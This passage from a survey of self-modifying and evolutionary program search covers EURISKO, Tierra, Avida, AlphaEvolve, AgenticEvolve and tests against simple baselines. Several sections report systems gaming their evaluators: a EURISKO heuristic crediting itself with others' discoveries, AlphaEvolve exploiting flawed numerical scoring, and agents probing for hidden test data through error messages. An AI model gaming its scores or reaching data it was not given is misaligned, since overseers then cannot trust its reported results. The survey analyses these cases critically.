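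EURISKO was less successful at editing the rest of its program. Lenat had stored its control loop as records too, so that EURISKO could rewrite it, but he reports that these rewrites always resulted in bugs. EURISKO also swapped two equality tests in its own code, a fast one and a slower, more general one. Most swaps to the fast test introduced bugs and most swaps to the general one were useless, but a few edits improved the code.

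### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the design, simulated a battle between the fleets and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into design rules, which guided later changes. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles.

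Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet won with 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left the opponent with one ship and EURISKO with 46.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat told Johnson that they published the final version only about a week before the event. Many of EURISKO's specific design rules were now useless, but some general ones still worked, such as choosing nearly extreme values. A very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won again, and the organisers then asked Lenat not to come back.

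Lenat divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He said that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs but that neither could have won alone. The split is only his impression. Nobody compared the fleet with one Lenat could have designed using an ordinary simulator, or with the best fleet from the same number of random changes.

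Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admits that such tricks have little application to real navies. They won matches in the tournament because it used the same rules as the simulator, but few problems have an evaluator that matches the goal so exactly.

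Results elsewhere were more modest. In mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. EURISKO did better in circuit design, where Lenat worked with an expert and about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson later disagreed about what EURISKO implies for the speed of AI progress.)

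### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated quickly reached almost the maximum worth rating. Lenat found that it made no discoveries of its own. When another part of the system produced a highly rated conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In Lenat's EURISKO, a heuristic's score rose without any useful work behind it, which is a clear case of evaluator overfitting. This required no intention, because a system that keeps whatever scores high will also keep a rule that can raise its own score directly. The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the program in a protected layer that the rest could not modify. Agents built on language models have since gamed their objectives too.

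Another machine-made heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic early on, among the first, which solved the problem.

### Competing explanations of AM

Lenat at first credited AM's success to its heuristics and blamed its decline on the lack of new ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown put much more weight on how AM represented its concepts. AM stored mathematical definitions as short programs in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, so a small edit to one definition often produced another meaningful one. Lenat's example is the definition of a set of sets, which tests whether something is a set and whether all its members are sets. Changing "set" to "list" defines a list of lists, also a sensible concept.

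As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and simple edits rarely produced anything useful. Heuristics were even harder to edit, since some had conditions or actions more than a page long. In EURISKO, Lenat therefore split each heuristic into many small slots, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. He reports that edits then produced good heuristics much more often. This is plausible, but Lenat was judging his own change, and he doesn't give success rates from before and after.

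Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, adds a different explanation, based on a partial reimplementation of both programs. AM reached numbers through a heuristic that chose one standard representative for all lists of the same length. Lenat recognised these representatives as numbers and named them. The heuristic was useful only once, because it could detect only a few simple kinds of change to a list and its own output had too little structure for it to work on. Haase concludes that a discovery program stalls unless its methods can build on the concepts they produce.

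Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) questioned whether outsiders could know how AM worked at all, calling its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The 1990 reprint of their article opens with the broader complaint that AI researchers sometimes present a theory alongside a program that may not match it in detail, then treat the program as support for the theory. Lenat accepted much of this. He said that AM's code had about 150 separate rules, some of them very large, rather than the 243 he had listed.

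In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich pointed out that nobody had properly tested any of Lenat's explanations, including a third that had appeared by then, that the programs lacked the everyday knowledge people share. Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts simply generated a large proportion of interesting ones. He wrote that AM rarely edited the internal code of its concepts, which, if true, seriously weakens the Lisp explanation. He also cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and other AM concepts by brute force, without editing any internal code. But Shen already knew what AM had found, and it is easier to choose operators that lead to known concepts than to new ones.

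### The recovered source code

For decades, researchers could not check these explanations against the programs, because Lenat said he had kept no copies. Lenat died in 2023, and that November a programmer called White_Flame searched an archive of old Stanford files for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found AM, EURISKO and some files related to Traveller. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the archive had kept the files behind a password during Lenat's lifetime. Another user, seveno4, then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in a modern version of its original Lisp system.

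The code shows that EURISKO was a working program, and anyone can now compare it with Lenat's descriptions. It does not yet confirm the Traveller result. The instructions in seveno4's *EURISKO* repository cover compiling and starting the program but not repeating the fleet design. The recovered files may also differ from the version Lenat ran on Xerox machines in 1981, and repeating the original run would require his daily decisions about what to delete and reward.

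### Tierra

Digital organisms are programs that evolve without anyone scoring them. Their fitness is how well they survive and reproduce. The ecologist Thomas Ray first ran one such system, Tierra, in 1990. Its programs live in a shared memory, compete for processor time and copy themselves, with occasional random errors. When the memory fills up, the system deletes programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that have made errors.

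Ray wrote the first program himself, with 80 instructions. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so under his usual settings the programs shrank. Parasites with 45 instructions appeared, which had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts evolved resistance, and later programs took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. The shortest self-sufficient program had 22 instructions.

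Ray had not planned any of these strategies, and some of the changes made the programs copy themselves much faster. But the changes did not make Tierra's programs better at search. The programs did not learn which mutations were promising, and they shrank mostly by losing parts of a program that already worked. Ray later ran a version across a network of computers, hoping for an explosion of complexity like the one in the early history of animals, but it did not happen.

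### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida, which researchers at the California Institute of Technology created in 1993, rewards self-copying programs for useful computation. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (Bryson and Ofria, 2013) describes how these programs reproduce. A program requests memory for its offspring, runs a loop that copies its own instructions one at a time, and then divides. Mutations can change, insert or delete instructions in the offspring. A program also receives numbers from its environment, and if it outputs a rewarded function of them, it can earn extra processor time and reproduce faster.

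In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study how complex functions evolve. Their hardest target was EQU, which compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever the bits match. The only logic instruction was NAND, which returns 0 when both input bits are 1 and otherwise returns 1. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations. Lenski and his colleagues also rewarded eight simpler functions:

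| Fewest NAND operations needed | Functions | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

Fifty populations started from a program that could copy itself but could not compute any of the nine functions. EQU evolved in 23 of them. Another 50 populations were rewarded only for EQU, and it never evolved. If rewarding the simpler functions made no difference, a gap this large in favour of rewarding them would occur by chance about four times in a billion.

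The first program to compute EQU in a population differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it depended on many earlier ones. In the lineage the team studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful when they occurred. Some of the harmful mutations helped lead to EQU, so a search that accepted only improvements could have missed it. EQU could still evolve when the team stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, so no single intermediate function was essential.

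The experiment shows that selection can build a complex function from simpler ones. The result also depended heavily on the evaluator, because people chose the nine functions and gave larger rewards for harder ones. Most of GenProg's repair problems lacked this kind of partial credit.

Bryson and Ofria tested how much the instruction set matters by evolving 200 populations with each version of it in each of seven environments. Letting programs specify more precisely which data an instruction used, and separating input from output, helped in most environments. Most other changes had no systematic effect, which counts against the idea that evolution works only when a designer finds exactly the right language. However, people had designed all the versions with evolution in mind.

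### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's team each began with a handwritten replicator. In their 2024 paper *Computational Life*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago asked whether one could arise from random code. They filled a simulated soup with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. In each interaction, they joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could read and overwrite itself, and separated the two halves. The language had ten instructions, including some that copied a single byte. The experiment used no rewards or fitness scores.

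Little happened at first, but in about 40% of runs a self-replicating program appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over much of the soup. Replicators could arise even without random mutation, because the programs changed one another's code.

Andrew Pargellis had already reported spontaneous replicators in a simpler system in 1996. In 2017, Nitash C G and colleagues tested all 209 billion Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could copy themselves, or about one in 230 million. The 2024 work showed that replicators could appear in several languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a real 1970s processor. They did not appear in SUBLEQ, another very simple language, where the shortest known replicator is much longer.

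New kinds of replicator sometimes displaced earlier ones. In the Z80 runs, for example, programs that copied themselves with block-copy instructions replaced others that used a slower method. Agüera y Arcas later argued in his book *What Is Intelligence?* that mergers between replicators are a major source of complexity in life. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that replication can begin without a designed replicator. They do not show replicators continuing to gain new abilities indefinitely.

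### Why progress levelled off

These systems probably levelled off for different reasons. In Tierra, a program that already copied itself efficiently had little more to gain except an advantage over its neighbours. Avida also rewarded programs for computing nine functions. A program that computed all nine could still become faster, but it would get no reward for computing a tenth. The 2024 soups rewarded nothing except being copied. In all three, the environment limited what selection could favour, so more computing power would not necessarily have produced more interesting programs.

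AM's hit rate collapsed while mathematics still had many valuable concepts for it to find. EURISKO could write new heuristics and even create new kinds of slot, but this did not make every other part of the search easier to improve. It still relied on Lenat to remove bad ideas and judge what was interesting, and its attempts to rewrite its control code failed altogether.

We can be more confident about the cause in Avida than in EURISKO because Lenski's team ran many populations and changed the rewards. None of the 50 runs without the simpler rewards succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. EURISKO's two victories show that Lenat and his program could beat human designers at one game, but we can't separate the effect of self-modification from that of the simulator, the computing time or Lenat's choices. The second win was not an independent test, since it reused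 the program and some of the heuristics from the first.

The recovered code allows a better test. Researchers could run EURISKO many times with the 1981 rules and the same starting fleet, with and without the ability to change its heuristics, and compare the results with those from random changes over the same number of battles. They would have to leave out Lenat's daily editing or apply the same editing to every version.

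## Systems in which a language model proposes the changes

Lenat had to break EURISKO's heuristics into small pieces so that simple edits to them would often be useful. A language model trained on human code can make consistent changes to many lines at once. Since 2022, researchers have used such models in place of random mutation, and the resulting systems have improved on some mathematical records and improved parts of Google's software.

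### A model as the mutation operator

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a diff model, a language model trained on changes that programmers had saved to GitHub. The model learns to predict each change from the original file and the programmer's short note about the change. To mutate a program, the search gives the model the program and a note such as "Small change to make_walker function". Programmers mostly save code that works, so programs edited in similar ways usually run too.

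Lehman and colleagues compared the diff model with ordinary GP mutation on a repair task. The correct program adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one at a time and then changing the two to a three. A single edit had to fix every bug. The diff model could fix all five, but GP mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts. If a random edit had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing each bug independently, it would fix all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. For the diff model, the number of bugs mattered less than the number of different kinds of bug, presumably because the four wrong names are the same mistake repeated.

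This task is a standard exercise, so the training data probably contained many correct versions. A second experiment used Sodarace, a simulation of two-dimensional walking robots that was absent from the model's training data. The search started from one mediocre handwritten program and produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that output working robots. The model's general knowledge of Python was evidently enough to make useful changes in an unfamiliar domain.

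A special diff model was unnecessary. Lehman and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's general code models repaired the planted bugs more often when suitably prompted. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) later set out a general version of GP in which a prompted language model carries out the evolutionary operators.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the method to open problems in mathematics. A person writes a program with one important function left to improve, and the model rewrites only that function. One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a grid with no three in a line. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and lines can wrap around its edges. FunSearch evolved programs that construct such sets, and some of the sets were larger than any known before. *Measuring Progress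 in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts this among the first language-model-driven results on open problems.

FunSearch also evolved a rule for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must be placed permanently in a fixed-size bin. The usual rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) later tested both rules on 20 standard problems. Compared with a theoretical lower bound, Best Fit used 5.8% more bins and FunSearch's rule used 5.3% more.

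AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended FunSearch to much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems roughly as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function of 10 to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines at once |
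| Model samples needed | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | better results from stronger models |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | earlier solutions, scores, instructions and background |

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the system with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. A cycle works like this:

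1. **Mark the code.** The user supplies a complete program and puts comments around the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. Everything else stays fixed, including a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The marked blocks can start out very crude, such as a function that always returns the same number.
2. **Choose earlier programs.** AlphaEvolve draws a parent from its database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
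3. **Build the prompt.** The prompt contains these programs, their scores and the user's instructions, and sometimes equations or research papers. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%. The model can also write extra instructions for the prompt, which evolve in a database of their own.
4. **Ask a model.** The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied many ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
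5. **Apply the edit.** The reply consists of pairs of passages. The first passage in each pair copies the exact lines to remove, and the second gives the lines to put there. In the example, the model adds layers to the network and switches to a training method that discourages large weights.
6. **Test the child.** The new program first runs on small, easy tests. It moves on to harder ones only if it does well enough.
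7. **Store the result.** The program and its scores go into the database, where later cycles can use them.

Both changes in the example edit are common ways to improve an image classifier, and the model could draw on its training data for them.

Testing in stages saves a lot of computing. Suppose a full test takes 100 hours and the search tries 1,000 candidates, for a total of 100,000 hours. If a one-hour test eliminates 90% of them, the total falls to 11,000 hours. But the short test may also eliminate a program that would have done well on the long one.

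In genetic programming terms, each edit is a mutation of the parent. AlphaEvolve has no separate crossover step. The nearest equivalent is that the model can copy ideas into the parent from other programs in the prompt. Selection happens when the staged tests remove weak candidates and when parents are chosen. The database serves as the archive. Its design draws on island models, which keep several partly separate populations, and on MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features, so a long program can survive even when a short one scores higher.

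For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for an answer rather than programs that state one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer found so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model can then start a search through millions of possibilities, each of which takes little compute to check. Early programs in a run tend to make large improvements to poor answers, and later ones tend to make small adjustments to good answers.

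### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice, first on 2×2 blocks and then inside them, takes 7 × 7, or 49. Methods of this type have the following form, where A and B are the matrices to multiply and C is their product:

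```
mᵣ = (weighted sum of entries of A) × (weighted sum of entries of B),   r = 1, …, R
each entry of C = weighted sum of m₁, …, m_R
```

The task is to find weights that give the right product for all A and B with a small R. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard program that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve changed this program 15 times, altering how it chose starting weights, measured error and added random noise. The evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so that a solution had to be exact. It scored each version by the lowest R that version reached and how many random starts reached that R. AlphaEvolve improved the best known R for 14 matrix sizes, for example lowering it from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix.

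Saving one multiplication in 49 matters mainly because the method also works on blocks of a larger matrix. Repeatedly splitting the matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks saves about 2% of the multiplications at every level, so the number needed for n×n matrices grows as n to the power 2.792 instead of 2.807. Ordinary software does not necessarily become 2% faster, because additions and moving data also take time.

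The claim of a first improvement in 56 years depends on some conditions. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published an identity that already gives 48 multiplications for ordinary numbers:

```
x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂
```

Each of the 16 entries in a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, so it needs two products of the first kind, or 32 in all. The products x₁x₂ and y₁y₂ each depend on only one row or one column, so they can be reused across entries and add only 16 more. But the identity assumes that xy equals yx, which is false for matrices, so it doesn't work on blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed but didn't work recursively. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had found a recursive method with 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

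AlphaEvolve's new method uses complex weights, which is a drawback for real matrices because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had transformed the method into a version with 48 multiplications and only rational weights.

### Results inside Google

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of processors while it still has free memory wastes the memory, and the reverse can also happen. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

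```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs four processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with eight processors and 16 GB free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with eight processors and 80 GB free, m is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The formula ranks the first machine higher because the job would use equal shares of its free processors and memory.

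Novikov and colleagues evolved the formula in a simulator of past workloads and tested it on newer ones. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources across Google's machines compared with the existing rule. By May 2025, the formula had run in production for over a year.

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. It evolved the rule for splitting the work into tiles, using half of a set of realistic matrix sizes for the search and the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The two figures imply that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated experiments replaced months of engineering,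 although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks of engineering.

Gemini is also the model inside AlphaEvolve, so this is a small case of a system making its own training more efficient. It doesn't show that later versions of AlphaEvolve became better at finding such improvements.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues note that the tools Google uses later in the design process would have caught them anyway.

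Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports many further uses a year later. The system had become a regular tool in chip design, and it reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. On a power-grid problem, it helped a neural network find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These are the company's own figures, and the account lists no failed projects.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

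Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran a more informative test in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and set out to report failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on several. Preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours.

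In nearly all the problems, the goal was to find an object with some extreme property. One problem was to find a set with few members whose differences include every whole number from 1 up to a high limit. The set {0, 1, 4, 6}, for example, covers 1 to 6. Georgiev and colleagues score a set by squaring the number of members and dividing by the length of the range covered, and lower is better. This set scores 16/6, or 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers. AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the team supplied code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets.

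A very small hint could greatly improve the results. In a problem about sets of points over a finite field with q elements, AlphaEvolve at first found sets smaller than q² by only an amount on the order of q log q. After the team told it that a reduction of about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, it eventually found such sets. Georgiev and colleagues also say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

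In one success, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a finite-field version of the Kakeya problem, which asks for a small set containing a line in every direction. Deep Think, a Gemini-based reasoning system, then proved a formula for the set's size. AlphaProof turned the three-dimensional proof into one that a computer could check, but the four-dimensional proof was too hard for it, so the mathematicians checked that one by hand. The construction improved only the smaller terms of the formula.

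AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in its evaluators. In the first problem the team tried, it had to propose a function f that made one quantity large compared with the square of the area under f. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed extremely irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. For example, an area estimate based on sampled points can miss tall spikes between them. Georgiev and colleagues say that next time they would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which are much harder to exploit in this way.

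A more gradual score often helped too. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, counting the touching pairs gave the search little guidance. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster progress, because it improved as the cylinders got closer, even before they touched.

Stronger models were not always better value. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per token, and many runs with the cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars. But on the finite-field problem above, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Adding some of the cheap model's suggestions to a strong model's run sometimes helped, perhaps because they made the candidates more varied.

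Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that are within reach of known ideas but that nobody had found because combining those ideas takes so much time. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Fewer samples, and agents that experiment

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that the company Sakana AI released in 2025, is designed to need fewer samples from the model. *GoalEvolve* (2026) attributes ShinkaEvolve's efficiency to better sampling of parents, a filter that rejects candidates too similar to earlier ones, and a method for choosing among several language models during the run. ShinkaEvolve's developers reported a record in packing circles into a square after about 150 samples, whereas AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands. Comparisons between such systems depend on the problems and settings. *CodeEvolve*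 (2025) reports that a system of the same name beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

In AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues give each island a persistent agent that keeps one conversation throughout the run. The agent can edit the program and run up to ten experiments of its own before each submission. In the earlier systems, the model normally writes a candidate in a single reply without running any code, so it learns how a program behaves only from the official evaluation.

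In one bin-packing run, the agent first simulated 400 sequences of items under Best Fit. It found that 58% of the waste came from bins with less than 20 units of space left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much of a bin's remaining space would eventually be wasted, and wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces this expected waste the most. The first program it submitted cut the excess over the lower bound from 6.55% to 5.39% on test cases that the agent could not see.

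Peng and colleagues compared the system with an otherwise identical version that could not run experiments, and with OpenEvolve. Each figure below is the excess over the lower bound on the 20 standard bin-packing problems, averaged over five runs. The cost of a run is in brackets.

| Language model | AgenticEvolve | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.92% ($1.08) | 5.12% ($0.42) | 5.12% ($3.06) |
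| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.14% ($4.48) | 5.61% ($0.56) | 4.95% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.10% ($3.69) | 5.32% ($0.34) | 5.50% ($1.10) |

AgenticEvolve also had the best average with each of the three models on a factory-scheduling task. The version without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve on either task, so the persistent conversation alone probably added little. The experiments made each run several times as expensive, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether the cheaper version would catch up if the money saved went to more submissions. All three models were small and inexpensive.

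AgenticEvolve also recovered the structure of the correct formula in eleven of twelve problems in symbolic regression, one of GP's stronger areas. The version without experiments recovered six, and PySR, a GP system, recovered one. Each method ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change if the runs were repeated.

Agents that can run code have more ways to look for the answers. In an earlier run, a candidate program used a file path in an error message to find the training data. Peng and colleagues then restricted the error messages. Agents still tried to reach hidden data, but an audit found that none succeeded in the final runs. The system relied on access rules and checks afterward rather than a secure sandbox.

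Newer designs give the agent still more control. *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that the model in AlphaEvolve-style systems only proposes candidates inside a loop that people designed. Its agents instead write their own tools as they work. In CORAL, another 2026 system, agents can inspect every earlier attempt and choose their own parents. *Organon* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which tests exploration strategies on recordings of past runs before using those strategies again. An agent that chooses the parents and plans the tests does much of what the evolutionary algorithm used to do. Peng and colleagues consider it an open question how much of that algorithm is still necessary.

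### Automatic evaluators and showcase results

All these systems need an automatic evaluator that is fast enough for the number of candidates they generate. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate if many machines share the work, but it cannot rely on a person to run a laboratory experiment for each one. Novikov and colleagues therefore limited it to tasks that a computer can grade.

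Google's best results also came on tasks where a bad candidate could do little harm. Borg removed the machines that couldn't run the job before the evolved formula ranked the rest. The kernel's tiling rule changed how the work was divided but not the mathematical operation. For compiler-generated code, where an edit could introduce an error, AlphaEvolve checked each candidate on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

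A list of successes does not show how often such a system works. Novikov and colleagues give a success rate for AlphaEvolve in mathematics, but not for the industrial examples. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. But they had chosen problems that suited it, and many of the matches may have been cases where no improvement was possible.

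These lists also don't show how much people contributed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours to set up a typical problem, but getting a useful result can take much longer than making a first attempt.

A system can also break a record because few people had tried hard to improve on it. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with more conventional, gradient-based methods. After seeing that result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer and reached 0.961, a much larger gain than its first.

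A result can also come partly from the model's training data. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction was largely the same as one in a published paper. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the model could have learned the idea in training. Even a result that is certainly new doesn't show that the evolutionary machinery was necessary. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new records for $28 with a single Python script that keeps one best program and makes one model call per round.

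## Controlled tests of what the evolutionary loop adds

When a system like AlphaEvolve finds a better program, the improvement could come from the language model, the number of attempts, the way people framed the problem, or the evolutionary loop. A successful run can't show how much each contributed because all four are present. Controlled tests keep the model and the problem the same and remove parts of the loop.

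### Two methods without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares several evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best program. Sequential conditioned sampling works in rounds. In the mathematical tests, the model first wrote 20 programs from the task description. In each later round, its prompts also contained three programs from the round before, with their scores. After ten rounds, the search restarted from scratch.

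Neither method selects parents by fitness. Sequential sampling picks its three examples at random from the programs that ran successfully, so a poor program is as likely to appear in a prompt as a good one. The prompt still includes the scores, so the model can imitate the best of the three.

| Task | Compared with | Limit | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
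|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 of model calls per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | AIDE, a system built for them | 24 hours each | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten programming-contest problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs each | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Designing scaffolds for a small model | ShinkaEvolve | about 50 to 60 tested scaffolds | no clear difference | not tested |

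The mathematical results are closer to a draw than "6 of 9" suggests. Sequential sampling was strictly better on four problems, ShinkaEvolve on three, and they tied on two. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. They do not seem to have been biased against ShinkaEvolve, since their coauthor Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs.

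The $20 limit was more than the $12 ShinkaEvolve's developers spent on their circle-packing run, but it was small for some problems. One such problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593.

In the scaffold test, each method designed scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics competition. The winning scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's questions, partly because the searches had selected scaffolds that scored well by luck. All of them did worse than a scaffold that a person could write in minutes, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

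### The prompt and the formulation

Gideoni and colleagues found that what people put into a search often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and several hints about good arrangements. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain description of the task. Both simple methods, however, did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the plain one. When a comparison gives each system its own prompt, a difference in results may therefore come from the hints rather than the search method.

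Changing the formulation had an even clearer effect. In one problem, a program chooses the coefficients of a function that yields a mathematical bound, and a lower bound is better. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by hand, allowing the function twice as many terms and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large.

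### Ablations that favour evolution

An ablation removes one component of a system and measures the effect. Developers' published ablations usually favour the full system. *CodeEvolve* compares its full method with a plainer evolutionary search and with a version that repeatedly gives the model the same starting program. Only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's score for packing 32 circles into a square. With 26 circles, the plainer search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.

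The same experiments include one of the few direct tests of recombination. CodeEvolve implements crossover by showing the model two or three other programs alongside the parent. The search beat AlphaEvolve's score for 32 circles when the model saw these extra programs but not the parent's ancestors. Without the extra programs, it did not beat that score, even when the model could see the ancestors. Removing the archive also worsened the results.

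Novikov and colleagues reported a similar advantage for the full AlphaEvolve system on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. ShinkaEvolve reported that its rule for choosing parents helped on circle packing.

Several differences could explain why CodeEvolve's results look better for evolution than those of Gideoni and colleagues:

- CodeEvolve's control has to edit the same starting program every time, while independent sampling writes a whole program from the task description. A weak starting program could hold the control back.
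- CodeEvolve's developers measured progress by the number of evaluations, which ignores the cost of longer prompts. Gideoni and colleagues matched spending on the mathematical problems.
- The CodeEvolve ablations used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which may need more help from the loop than Gemini 2.5 Pro does.
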